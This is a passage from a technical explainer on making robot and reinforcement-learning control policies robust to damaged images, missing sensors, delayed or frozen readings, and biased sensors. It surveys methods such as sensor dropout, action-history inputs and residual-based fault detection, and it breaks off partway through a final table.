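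The large gains came on kinds of image damage included in training. Guo and colleagues say that training did not include external pushes on the arm, and success under those pushes rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. A version trained only on motion errors also tests transfer, since all the image damage was new to it. Its success doubled to 40.8% with dead pixels but fell from 73.3% to 64.1% under rotation. Its average over the six kinds of image damage was 62.0%, about the same as π0's 62.6%.

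### Changing the architecture

StableVLA replaces the projector of VLA-Adapter, a small VLA with about 0.5 billion weights. The vision encoder represents every patch with the same set of features, and the new projector measures how strongly each pair of features varies together across the image. Features that respond to the same object tend to vary together, while random noise does not. A gate between 0 and 1 then weakens features that vary with few others. Because this filtering can also remove fine detail, StableVLA adds the filtered result to the output of an ordinary projector.

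Fu and colleagues trained StableVLA without the test corruptions, using only mild cropping and colour changes. The colour changes may have helped with the brightness and saturation tests, but not with blur or noise. Averaged over the four suites at severity 5, VLA-Adapter completed 40% of episodes and StableVLA 67%. Fu and colleagues tuned some settings separately for each suite, which may favour StableVLA.

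The average gains from the three remedies are similar, but only StableVLA's came mostly from damage absent from its training:

| Remedy and base model | Test | Before | After | Had it trained on this damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT with π0.5 | five kinds of damage, Long suite | 57% | 86% | yes |
| RobustVLA with π0 | six kinds of damage | 63% | 90% | yes |
| StableVLA in place of VLA-Adapter | up to 19 kinds, severity 5, four suites | 40% | 67% | mostly no |

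The base models, tasks and severities differ, so the table cannot show which remedy is best. No experiment described here compares all three on the same model or combines them.

### Oil on a real lens

Fu and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot with oil or a plastic cover on the camera lens, and with noise and blur added by software. StableVLA's success rate fell the least of the models they tested. The table converts the drops they report into success rates, averaged over four tasks.

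| Model | Clean | Oil | Plastic cover | Added blur | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82.5% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 20.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | 57.5% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 7.5% |
| StableVLA | 60.0% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 46.7% | 33.3% |

π0.5, which had trained on far more robot data, still had higher success rates than StableVLA with oil, the cover or blur. The figures for oil and the cover come from 40 trials each, so these differences could be due to chance. StableVLA's lead over VLA-Adapter with the plastic cover is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

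Guo and colleagues tested RobustVLA on a different real arm, but damaged the images with the same software they used in simulation. After training on 25 demonstrations of a bowl-lifting task, RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5% of disturbed trials and π0 in 37.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 95.0% and 65.0%.

### Several faults at once

Most of these experiments took place in simulation, on very few types of robot and with one fault at a time. None included a camera that goes blank or repeats an old frame.

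A single accident can cause several faults. For example, a collision might twist the scene camera by 10° and also shift the robot's base by 5 cm and rotate it by 10°. In tests by Cui and colleagues, the camera change alone reduced success to 64% of its normal rate, and the base change alone reduced it to 74%. If their effects were independent, both together would reduce it to about 47% of normal, which is a success rate of 44%. The real rate could be lower, because camera, colour and background changes in the Distracting Control Suite did more harm together than they would have if their effects were independent.

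Guo and colleagues also tested combined faults, pairing a random change to the input with a random disturbance of the robot's motions. RobustVLA's success rate on these pairs was 14.5 percentage points higher than π0's, about the same as its lead on single faults.

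## Training agents to work when a sensor is missing

A blank camera or a disconnected lidar removes a whole input, and none of the robot tests above included such a loss. A second sensor can compensate only if the policy has learned to act on that sensor alone. Sensor dropout trains the policy to do this by switching off whole sensors at random.

### Why more sensors can make a policy more fragile

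Suppose two sensors both measure a car's offset x from the centre of a track, and the correct steering action equals x. A linear policy computes

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

While both sensors work, any weights that sum to 1 earn the same reward, as in the earlier example with a misleading background. Training may produce w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, perhaps because the first sensor is easier to learn from. If that sensor fails and outputs 0, the car stops steering even though the other sensor still works.

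*Sensor Fusion for Robot Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bohez, Verbelen and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that had to drive up to a drinks can using one lidar on its body and two in the corners of the arena, which sent their data over Wi-Fi. In simulation, a policy trained with all three lidars beat one trained with the robot's own lidar alone, but it did worse than random actions when the two remote lidars were missing.

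### The sensor dropout procedure

Ordinary dropout switches off individual numbers inside a network during training. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, switch off all the numbers from one sensor together. Their agents drove in a racing simulator with a camera, a laser range finder and the car's physical state, such as its speed and position on the track. The procedure has four steps:

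1. Draw a mask that sets δᵢ to 1 if sensor i stays on and to 0 if it goes off. Exclude the mask that switches off everything, which leaves 2ᴹ − 1 masks for M sensors, or seven for three.
2. Multiply sensor i's features by δᵢ. These are the Kᵢ numbers that the network's first layers extract from that sensor.
3. Multiply the remaining features by α = ΣKᵢ / ΣδᵢKᵢ, so that later layers receive inputs of a similar total size.
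4. Train a single policy over all the masks.

In the steering example, α is 2 when one sensor is missing. The policy is then correct under all three masks only if w₁ + w₂ = 1, 2w₁ = 1 and 2w₂ = 1, so both weights must be 0.5. Without rescaling, the conditions would be w₁ + w₂ = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, which no weights can meet.

This rescaling depends on the number of features, regardless of their quality. The camera supplied 87.9% of the features in the racing simulator, so losing the camera multiplies the remaining features by about 8.3. In a linear policy, the same conditions would put 88% of the weight on the camera, however noisy it was. A builder can avoid this by compressing every sensor's data to the same number of features.

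Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with sensor dropout could still drive on the physical state alone, while those trained with ordinary dropout, or with none, did far worse without the camera. The test was fairly easy because the physical state includes the car's position relative to the centre line and the track had no other cars.

A policy may also jerk the wheel when a sensor disappears, because it steers differently depending on which sensors are masked. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for these differences. With one learning algorithm, the variance in steering across masks was 0.118 without sensor dropout, 0.082 with it, and 0.014 with both dropout and the penalty.

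Bohez and colleagues used a similar method, DropPath, which dropped each remote lidar with probability 0.5 and always kept the robot's own. It worked poorly when used from the start of training, so they first trained a network with all the lidars, then trained it further to reproduce its original value estimates with some lidars missing. With only the robot's own lidar, the final network performed as well as a policy trained on that lidar alone. With all three, it performed almost as well as before the second stage. Liu and colleagues didn't have this problem with a single stage of training, so the second stage is worth trying only if the simpler method fails.

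### How long each mask should last

If training drops a sensor independently at each step with probability 0.3, the chance that it is missing for any given ten steps in a row is only about six in a million. A policy with memory can fill the shorter gaps with the last reading, and one without memory gets the sensor back before the agent has drifted far off course. Neither learns much about permanent loss, which requires training with a mask that lasts the whole episode.

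The second training stage of Bohez and colleagues has a related weakness, because it used experience the original policy had gathered with all its sensors. That data contained few of the situations a robot with a missing sensor gets into.

No experiment described here compares the two schedules directly. A sensible mixture would hold most masks for a whole episode and start some partway through, so that training also covers the moment of failure. When every sensor briefly drops out at once, the policy has to rely on memory instead.

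### Zeros, averages and flags

The policy needs a number in place of the missing reading, and that number may also be a valid reading. For example, if a car's speedometer disconnects and the policy receives the car's average speed of 10 m/s instead, that input is identical to a real reading of 10 m/s.

| Replacement | Input when the speedometer is missing | When a working speedometer gives the same input |
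|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the car is standing still |
| Average | 10 | the car is moving at 10 m/s |
| Zero and a flag | 0, flag 0 | never, because a stationary car gives 0, flag 1 |

If the true speed is 20 m/s and the target is 15 m/s, a policy that receives 0 wrongly accelerates hard, and one that receives 10 wrongly accelerates gently. Only the flag marking the reading as missing lets the policy learn a separate response, such as slowing down.

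The meaning of a zero also depends on whether the input is a distance or its inverse. Bohez and colleagues set missing lidar rays to 0, a distance that would mean an obstacle is touching the sensor. Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, give their drone the inverse of each distance, so 0 means free space. Without a flag for missing data, a direction that no camera covers would look like the safest way to fly.

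Their policy merges the images from the drone's depth cameras into one panorama, with a flag for each direction that a camera covers. The flags helped only in combination with an extra loss, which trained the network to reconstruct the panorama and the flags from its own encoding:

| Version | Success | Crash | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags and reconstruction loss | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Flags only | 66% | 10% | 24% |
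| Neither | 76% | 12% | 12% |

Both flags and rescaling require the system to know that a sensor is missing. A lost connection is easy to detect, but a faulty sensor that keeps delivering plausible values is much harder.

### A plasma controller with 114 sensors that can fail

In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained an agent without flags to mark missing sensors. The agent controls the shape of the plasma in DIII-D, an experimental fusion device that confines hot gas with magnetic fields. At the start of each simulated episode, they dropped each of 114 magnetic sensors with probability 0.3, and the dropped sensors stayed missing until the episode ended. They replaced each missing reading with that sensor's running average and multiplied the remaining readings by 1/0.7.

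The test, also in simulation, removed the 33 sensors that were actually out of use at DIII-D. The X-point in the table is where the plasma's boundary crosses itself.

| Training | Average shape error | Spread of X-point error across shapes (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Always without these 33 sensors | 3.4 cm | not stated |
| p = 0.1 | 5.4 cm | not stated |
| p = 0.3 | 4.1 cm | 1.6 cm |
| p = 0.5 | 3.9 cm | 15.4 cm |
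| No sensor dropout | 4.0 cm | 1.8 cm |

With p = 0.5, the agent lost control of the X-point for some shapes. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that p = 0.3 gives the best balance and makes the policy robust to missing sensors. But in the last row, from their separate test of the network's design, an agent trained without dropout did just as well on the same 33 losses. They list only one training run per dropout rate, so luck may explain some of the differences. The experiment shows that one policy can handle these 33 losses, but not that dropout is the reason.

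The dropout rate also limits the range of sensor losses the agent trains on. With p = 0.3, an episode loses 34 sensors on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so about 95% of episodes lose between 25 and 44. The 33 losses in the test are typical of training. A loss of 56 sensors is 4.5 standard deviations above the average. When Sorokin and colleagues removed 56 sensors at random, the error rose to 8.1 cm. When they instead kept the 58 sensors that most affected the network's estimate of the plasma's shape, the error was 5.7 cm.

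This agent is very unlikely to train even once with a fully working set of sensors, since the probability that all 114 survive the draw is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The agents trained with p = 0.5 or more did best with some sensors missing. Drawing a new value of p for each episode, for example from 0 to 0.6, would cover both light and heavy losses. A single broken cable can disable a whole group of neighbouring sensors, which independent draws rarely do, so some masks should drop such groups together.

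### Losing one of several cameras

Sensor dropout protects a policy only against relying on the sensors that are dropped in training. *LA-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot-arm policy with a scene camera and a wrist camera. Training sometimes dropped the wrist camera in one version, and either camera but never both in the other. On *LIBERO-Plus*, the second version raised success from 11.4% to 43.8% with changed camera viewpoints and from 42.0% to 67.1% with image noise. Success on the unaltered tasks rose by only 0.4 percentage points.

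The version that always had the scene camera probably relied on it too heavily. But the other version also had more dropout overall, averaging 0.19 missing cameras per training example instead of 0.10. Neither test removed a camera, so both give only indirect evidence about the effect of a missing camera. Ordinary image augmentation helped more than camera dropout with altered images. In the final design, removing augmentation lowered the *LIBERO-Plus* score by 13.0 points, while removing camera dropout lowered it by 4.0.

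In each training episode, Rehberg and Alexis gave a drone between one and four cameras in random positions. They then tested it by switching off one camera during flight.

| Cameras at the start | Success with no loss | Success after losing one in flight | Success with one fewer from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 74% | 78% |
| 3 | 91% | 85% | 87% |
| 4 | 94% | 92% | 91% |

The policy performed only slightly worse when it lost a camera in flight than when it had never had that camera, and with four cameras it performed no worse. Training on layouts that stayed fixed throughout each episode was therefore enough to prepare this policy, which has a memory, for a sudden loss.

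*From Pixels to Cooperation* (Akin, Sethi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for sound. Two simulated agents, one that could see and one that could only hear, had to find a beacon that made noise. Silencing the second agent's audio in half of the steps cut success from 91.4% to 85.2% for a recurrent world model that weighted its inputs by attention. For a version that joined the inputs without weighting them, success fell from 82.1% to 30.9%. Akin and colleagues credit the model's memory, but both versions had the same memory, so the method of combining inputs is more likely to be the cause. The paper deserves little weight because some of its citations are irrelevant to its claims, such as a study of facial-expression labels cited for noise in real sensors.

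### What the training costs

In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) trained robots to cross a simulated maze in which the camera went black inside a randomly placed square. The table compares the success of agents trained with and without missing sensors when all sensors are working. For the drone, the comparison is with policies that were each trained for one camera layout.

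| Agent | Trained without missing sensors | Trained with missing sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Maze robot, DreamerV3 | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Maze robot, TD3 | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| Maze robot, PPO with memory | 82.2% | 72.4% |
| Maze robot, PPO | 71.6% | 71.0% |
| Drone | 95% | 93% |
| LA-JEPA robot arm | 97.8% | 97.9% |

The maze robot's only sensor was its camera, so it had no sensor input during a blackout. This may explain why most of its agents lost more performance from the training. But DreamerV3's success rate in mazes with blackouts rose from 73.2% to 80.6%, although the 73.2% figure has a standard error of 6.8 points.

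### When no remaining sensor has the information

Training with sensor dropout cannot replace information that only the missing sensor carried. For example, the front lidar on Bohez and colleagues' robot could not detect the can when it was behind the robot. A policy trained only on the remaining sensors is therefore a useful baseline. If the dropout-trained policy already performs as well as this baseline, more dropout is unlikely to help, and the robot needs either another sensor or a way to look around.

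Rehberg and Alexis rewarded their drone for flying in directions that its cameras covered. In a real corridor, when its only working camera faced away from the goal, the drone turned to look before it moved. The DropPath training gives no such incentive, because its target values come from a network that always had every sensor and so never needed to turn the drone to look.

The reward can also lead a blind agent to risk a crash. In a version of the maze with lidar, Wisniewski and colleagues added strong noise to the readings over a large area. A PPO agent trained without noise reached the goal in 26 of 100 runs, crashed in 24, and ran out of time in the other 50. One trained with noise reached the goal in 49 and crashed in 51. The penalty for running out of time totaled 1 point, the same as for a crash, so stopping was never the better choice. A builder who wants a controlled stop has to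 penalize it less than a crash.

### Choosing backup sensors under a budget

If a sensor is missing with probability d and its backup fails independently with the same probability, both are missing with probability d². Which backups to buy also depends on what the other sensors can replace.

Suppose a vehicle earns a return of 100 if its camera or lidar works and 0 if both are missing, and each is missing on 10% of trips. Its wheel-speed sensor is missing on 1% of trips, and this halves the return on those trips. A backup costs the same for each of the three sensors.

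| Backups | Gain in expected return |
|---|---|
| Camera | 0.90 |
| Lidar | 0.90 |
| Wheel speed | 0.49 |
| Camera and lidar | 0.99 |
| Camera and wheel speed | 1.39 |

If the budget covers two backups, a second camera and a second wheel-speed sensor are a better pair than a second camera and a second lidar. The camera and lidar backups have the largest individual gains, but a second lidar adds only 0.09 once the camera has a backup.

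Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems*, automate this choice. They run the trained policy with each sensor missing and with each pair missing, and estimate the expected return from these results. They then choose the backups that maximise

Σ xᵢΔᵢ + Σ xᵢxⱼΔᵢⱼ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ C.

Here xᵢ is 1 if sensor i gets a backup and 0 otherwise, cᵢ is the cost of that backup, and C is the budget. Δᵢ is the gain from backing up only sensor i, and Δᵢⱼ is the extra gain or loss from backing up both i and j. For the camera and lidar, Δᵢⱼ is about −0.81. The problem is NP-hard, so Nüßlein and colleagues use a heuristic search. With ten sensors, though, a computer can check all 1,024 combinations.

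The method leaves out episodes in which three or more sensors are missing. With ten sensors, these are about 1% of episodes if each sensor is missing 5% of the time, but 32% if each is missing 20% of the time. The method also assumes that sensors fail independently. If a camera and its backup each fail 10% of the time, and half of those failures come from mud that covers both, both are missing about 5% of the time, rather than the 1% expected from independent failures. A backup in a different place or of a different type may be more useful than an exact copy.

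Dropout training changes how much return each loss costs, so a builder should finish it before measuring these returns and buying the backups.

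## Handling late, frozen and dropped readings

Many sensor faults are timing faults. A network delays a reading, a camera repeats its last frame, or a packet never arrives, and the agent has to act on old information. Delay alone can ruin a controller, as it did for the simulated hopper in *RobustRLlib*, even though every reading was correct when taken.

### How a delay makes a stable controller unstable

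Suppose a machine is x metres from its target, and at each step a controller moves it by −K times the measured distance. If the measurement arrives d steps late, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − K·x(t−d).

The gain K sets how strongly the controller reacts. The table describes a machine that starts at rest 1 m from its target, with K = 1.2.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
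| No delay | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One step of delay | 1.00 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 | −1.01 | −2.55 |

At step 1, the machine has passed the target. The delayed controller still receives the old reading of 1 m, so it moves the machine another 1.2 m in the same direction.

To find the largest safe gain, try a solution of the form x(t) = zᵗ. With one step of delay, this gives z² − z + K = 0. For K above ¼, both solutions are complex numbers of size √K, so the swings shrink only if K is below 1. At K = 1.2 they grow by about 10% per step. For any delay, K must be positive and below

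2·sin(π/(4d + 2)).

*At Stability's Edge* (2019) derives this limit for neural networks that train with delayed updates, which follow the same equation.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K must be below | 2 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.285 | 0.149 |

A lower gain therefore helps the controller tolerate delay, but it also slows every correction. With ten steps of delay, the controller can remove less than 15% of the measured error at each step.

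An observation certificate does not rule out this failure. If the machine starts 1 cm from its target and the certified radius is 5 cm, the late readings stay inside the norm ball until step 16. By then the swings have grown to about four times the starting distance.

### Wrong time stamps on a Mars helicopter

On 22 May 2021, a timing fault destabilized NASA's Ingenuity helicopter during its sixth flight on Mars. The helicopter estimated its motion by adding up measured accelerations and rotation rates, and corrected the estimate with 30 camera images a second. For each image, the software read the time stamp, predicted where known ground features should appear at that moment, and compared the prediction with the image.

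NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains that about 54 seconds into the Ingenuity Mars helicopter's sixth flight, a glitch lost one image and gave all later images inaccurate time stamps. At the planned speed of 4 m/s, a time stamp that is wrong by one frame interval shifts the helicopter's estimated position by about 13 cm. The software kept correcting errors that did not exist, and the helicopter rolled and pitched by more than 20 degrees.

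It still landed within about 5 m of the intended spot. NASA credits the controller's wide stability margin, which allowed for timing errors, and an earlier decision to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent. The swings stopped once the software stopped using the images, so for a short period, flying without the camera worked better than using images with the wrong timestamps.

### Adding past actions to the input

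An agent that knows the delay can correct for it, because it knows what it has done since the sensor took the reading. The standard repair gives the policy the newest available state together with the d actions that followed it:

(s(t−d), a(t−d), …, a(t−1)).

*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) formally defines this construction. The longer input makes the delayed task an ordinary one, so standard learning algorithms apply.

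In the example with K = 1.2, the delayed reading at step 1 is 1 m and the last action was −1.2 m. Their sum is −0.2 m, the machine's true position. The controller then moves it by +0.24 m, to 0.04 m, as it would without a delay.

This recovery is exact only if the machine moves predictably. If each step adds a random push with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the estimate after nine steps of delay is typically wrong by 1 × √9 = 3 cm, however well the agent has learned.

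The input also becomes harder to learn from as the delay grows. With four possible actions and ten steps of delay, each state can have 4¹⁰ (about a million) action histories. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends the method for constant or bounded delays and describes newer methods that compress the history.

### Random delays and time stamps

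Network delays usually vary. The agent can then use the newest reading and all the actions since the sensor took it. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) defines the input this way. The reading needs a time stamp so that the agent can tell which actions to include. In the example, a 1 m reading that is one step old implies a different current state from one that is three steps old.

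A builder can also hold every reading until the longest possible delay has passed. This makes the delay constant, but every reading is then as late as the worst one.

The delay between the agent and the motors can vary too, and the agent cannot know it in advance. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) labels each packet of actions with the time of the observation used to choose them. The resulting agent outperformed algorithms that assume a fixed delay.

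The newest reading is not always enough. If an arm hides an object from the camera, an older image that arrives late may be the only one that shows where the object is. Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, handle readings that arrive out of order. Their agent, DA-Dreamer, uses the world model from DreamerV3 as follows:

1. It stores readings with their time stamps and saves its estimate of the state from just before the first missing reading.
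2. When a late reading arrives, it goes back to the saved estimate and recomputes every step since then.
3. At each step it corrects the estimate with the reading from that moment, or relies on the world model's prediction if the reading is still missing.

The table compares this agent with two common shortcuts on simulated robot-arm tasks. One pauses the arm until a new image arrives, and the other treats the latest image as current.

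| Task | Pause, 0–5 steps late | Latest image, 0–5 steps late | DA-Dreamer, 0–5 steps late | Latest image, about 20 steps late | DA-Dreamer, about 20 steps late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button behind a wall | 0% | 99% | 90% | 12% | 91% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slide a plate | 0% | 69% | 97% | 5% | 45% |
| Reach a target | 5% | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

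When delays are short, acting on the latest image is often good enough. Pausing may work better in practice than in the experiments by Karamzade and colleagues, who cut episodes to 50 steps and so left little time to wait.

DA-Dreamer outperforms other methods on some tasks but not all. With delays of 0 to 20 steps, it scored 856 on a simulated humanoid, against 546 for the best competing method. On the hopper, it scored only 1,714, while a version that simply stacked the delayed readings scored 2,982. Its main practical advantage is that it can handle delays that differ from those in training. After training on delays of 0 to 20 steps, it improved when the delays became shorter and stayed stable when they became longer.

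Builders can also add the recomputation to a world-model agent that is already trained. Across six simulated tasks, an agent trained without delays did worse than one trained with delays on three tasks, about as well on two and better on one.

### Memory during an outage

When readings stop, the agent has to rely on information from earlier readings. A recurrent network stores this information in a list of numbers, which it updates at every step from the previous list and the new reading. A belief model keeps an explicit estimate of the state and its uncertainty, advances the estimate with a model of motion, and corrects it when a reading arrives. During an outage, it can only advance the estimate, not correct it. If a car's speed is uncertain by 0.5 m/s, the uncertainty in its position grows by 0.5 m every second.

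*Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for handling dropped frames. A Decision Transformer predicts the next action from a sequence of past observations, past actions and the return still to be earned. Hu and colleagues randomly removed frames from its training recordings and replaced each one with the most recent frame that was kept. They also gave the network a count of the steps since the last real frame. Like the flag for a missing sensor, this count indicates that a reading is missing, but it also gives the age of the substitute.

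On a simulated walker, performance barely fell when 80% of the frames were missing. An ordinary Decision Transformer and a standard agent scored close to zero once more than 67% of the frames were missing. In one demonstration, a simulated running robot received only its first frame and kept running smoothly for more than 24 steps.

These results are weaker evidence about long outages than the percentages suggest. Hu and colleagues dropped each frame independently, as in sensor dropout, which makes long gaps rare. Even at 80% loss, only about 1% of received frames are followed by a gap of 20 or more missing frames. Running is also repetitive, so the agent can continue its rhythm without new frames, but a car approaching a junction needs them.

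Noronha and Liang (2025), in *MEMBOT*, tested robot-arm tasks, where precise positions matter more. They trained a memory on demonstrations from several tasks, then fine-tuned it with a separate policy for each task, and replaced missing readings with zeros. The abstract reports that the agent keeps up to 80% of its peak performance when half the readings are missing. The detailed results show this on only one of three tasks:

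| Task | MEMBOT, all readings | MEMBOT, half the readings | No memory, all readings | No memory, half the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | 95.0% | 9.0% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| Press a handle | 82.0% | 7.0% | 39.3% | 1.0% |
| Close a drawer | 54.0% | 62.0% | 63.5% | 37.3% |

The drawer task is a weak test, since even a 20-step delay made no difference in experiments by Karamzade and colleagues. Memory helped on the other two tasks, but not enough to make the robot useful. The agent may have had too little practice with missing readings. Noronha and Liang describe hiding readings during training, but list training at different rates of missing readings as future work.

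### Continuing the motion or holding still

A robot that plans ahead can keep following its plan when sensor readings stop arriving. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents MGP-Long, which plans the motion for nearly the whole task at the start. It revises the remaining parts of the plan with the lowest confidence after each new observation, and follows the current plan if no observation arrives.

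They compared it with policies that plan only a short way ahead and hold still during a gap, and with a plan that is never revised. The first two columns of results cover ten difficult robot-arm tasks, and the last covers five tasks in which a target or obstacle keeps moving.

| Policy | During a gap | All observations | Some withheld | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP3 | holds still | 43.5% | 20.0% | 36.0% |
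| MGP-Short | holds still | 48.9% | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| Full plan, never revised | follows the plan | 34.0% | 34.0% | 10.0% |
| MGP-Long | follows the latest plan | 56.3% | 52.5% | 43.6% |

The short-range policies lost more than half of their successes when they held still during gaps in observations. Part of that loss comes from the rule to hold still, since the policies could have finished the motions they had already planned. But continuing for too long is also risky, because the plan that was never revised failed almost every time something moved. The tests withheld observations or moved the objects but did not do both at once, and a robot among people would face both.

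### Whether the memory itself needs training

Training a recurrent network together with a policy can be difficult, and earlier work often reported poor results. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2022) traced many of these results to implementation choices. Its recurrent implementation beat specialized methods on 18 of 21 tasks with incomplete observations.

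Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, left the recurrent part of the network at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. This can work because even an untrained recurrent part holds a fading trace of past inputs. If a stored value shrinks by 1% per step, 37% of it remains after 100 steps, and the trained layers can learn to use it.

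They tested two kinds of recurrent network, the GRU and the LRU. The GRU uses gates to control what it keeps, while the simpler LRU adds each input to a decaying sum.

| Test | GRU, trained | GRU, random | LRU, trained | LRU, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on robot control with positions or speeds hidden | 842.8 | 772.9 | 831.9 | 791.8 |
| Longest delay with perfect recall of one bit | 128 steps | 128 steps | 512 steps | 256 steps |

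On a set of 18 memory tasks, the random LRU scored 0.464 and the trained one 0.458, while the random GRU kept 89% of the trained GRU's score. A random memory needs no training, so these results make it a practical baseline for anyone considering a more elaborate one. However, none of these tasks interrupted a working sensor. To handle outages, the memory should also receive the agent's own actions, because they are the only new information it gets while the sensor sends no readings.

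### Blank frames and frozen frames

Many robot policies predict a new chunk of motions before the old one ends, so several predictions cover the same moment, and the robot carries out their weighted average. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) replaces the average with the median for each part of the motion. If five predictions are 0.1 and two are 0.9, the average is 0.33 and the median is 0.1. As long as fewer than half the predictions are faulty, the median stays within the range of the good ones.

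Jiang tested camera faults on a simulated arm that puts a can into a bin. The policy took new images every two control steps, and the fault affected a run of images in every seven.

| Blank images in every seven | Success with the average | Success with the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 12.0% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

When two images are blank, the median recovers only about a third of the loss. A policy that receives a blank image often predicts a wrong motion that lies within the range of the good predictions, so the median cannot exclude it.

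A frozen camera did far less harm than blank frames. Repeating an old image for the whole faulty run lowered success by at most 8 percentage points. The difference is probably because a blank image resembles nothing in the training data, while a recent image is nearly correct if the arm has hardly moved. When two images in seven are faulty, the freeze lasts only about four control steps. The blank-frame results come from one task in simulation, so the relative harm of the two faults could differ on another robot.

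### Why a frozen reading becomes dangerous

A frozen sensor amounts to a delay that grows by one step at every step. In the earlier equation, take K = 0.5 and let the reading freeze at 1 m:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working sensor | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Sensor frozen at 1 m | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

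For two steps the freeze does no harm and even brings the machine to its target sooner, so nobody will notice the fault if the sensor recovers at step 2. If the sensor stays frozen, the controller keeps pushing, as it did in the car with the stuck speedometer. By step 4 the machine is as far from the target as when it started and still moving away.

The median does not protect against a freeze that outlasts the overlapping predictions, because all of them then come from the same old image. Adding past actions does help. At step 4, the frozen reading plus the actions taken since it was recorded gives the true position, if the time stamp shows the reading's real age.

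A builder can set a time limit on how long a robot relies on an old image. If a gripper moves at 10 cm/s and the task tolerates an error of 2 cm, the robot can rely on an old image of a still scene for 0.2 seconds. After that it should slow down, since halving the speed doubles the time available, or stop if stopping is safe. A moving object shortens the limit, because the robot's record of its own actions doesn't include the object's motion.

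All of this depends on knowing how old a reading is. A faulty camera driver can put a new time stamp on every copy of an old frame, and then the agent has to detect the freeze from the readings themselves.

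## Detecting and isolating a stuck, biased or drifting sensor

A frozen camera can be easy to detect even when its driver puts new time stamps on old frames. Electronic noise changes some pixels in every real image, so two frames with identical pixels almost certainly come from one exposure. A small bias or slow drift leaves no such trace, because every reading is a plausible value.

Control engineers have studied these harder faults for half a century. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), by Alan Willsky of MIT, already covered several families of methods. Most follow the same five steps:

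1. Predict what each sensor should read.
2. Subtract the prediction from the reading to get the residual.
3. Test whether the residual is larger or more persistent than noise would make it.
4. Isolate the fault, which means finding the sensor responsible.
5. Respond, for example by ignoring that sensor.

*Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) argues that a detector's robustness depends mainly on how it forms the residual.

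### Why a biased reading can look normal

Suppose a machine is x from its target and its sensor reports y = x + b. At each step the controller moves the machine by −0.5y. It stops moving only when y = 0, so the true position settles at x = −b. With b = 20 cm:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 20 cm | 10 cm | 5 cm | 2.5 cm | 0 cm |
| True position | 0 cm | −10 cm | −15 cm | −17.5 cm | −20 cm |

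By step 10 the sensor reads exactly on target, but the machine is 20 cm off. A working sensor would give the same readings if a gust had pushed the machine 20 cm away at step 0, so no analysis of this sensor's readings and the controller's commands can distinguish the fault from a gust. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* lists detecting faults inside closed loops among the requirements that call for more advanced methods.

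### Duplicate sensors and physical links

The simplest source of the missing information is a duplicate sensor, since two working copies should agree. AGARD's *Fault Tolerance Design and Redundancy Management Techniques* (1980), a set of lectures for NATO's aerospace research group, explains that engineers wanted an alternative because duplicates add cost and weight, and their extra wires "make terrific antennas".

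Analytical redundancy uses physics to link different sensors. For example, a car on a straight, level road might measure its wheel speed, its speed by satellite and its acceleration. Adding up the acceleration over the last second predicts the change in speed, which gives three residuals:

- r₁ = wheel speed − satellite speed
- r₂ = change in wheel speed − change predicted from acceleration
- r₃ = change in satellite speed − change predicted from acceleration

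Each residual leaves out one sensor, so each fault has its own pattern. The values below ignore noise.

| Fault | r₁ (m/s) | r₂ (m/s) | r₃ (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
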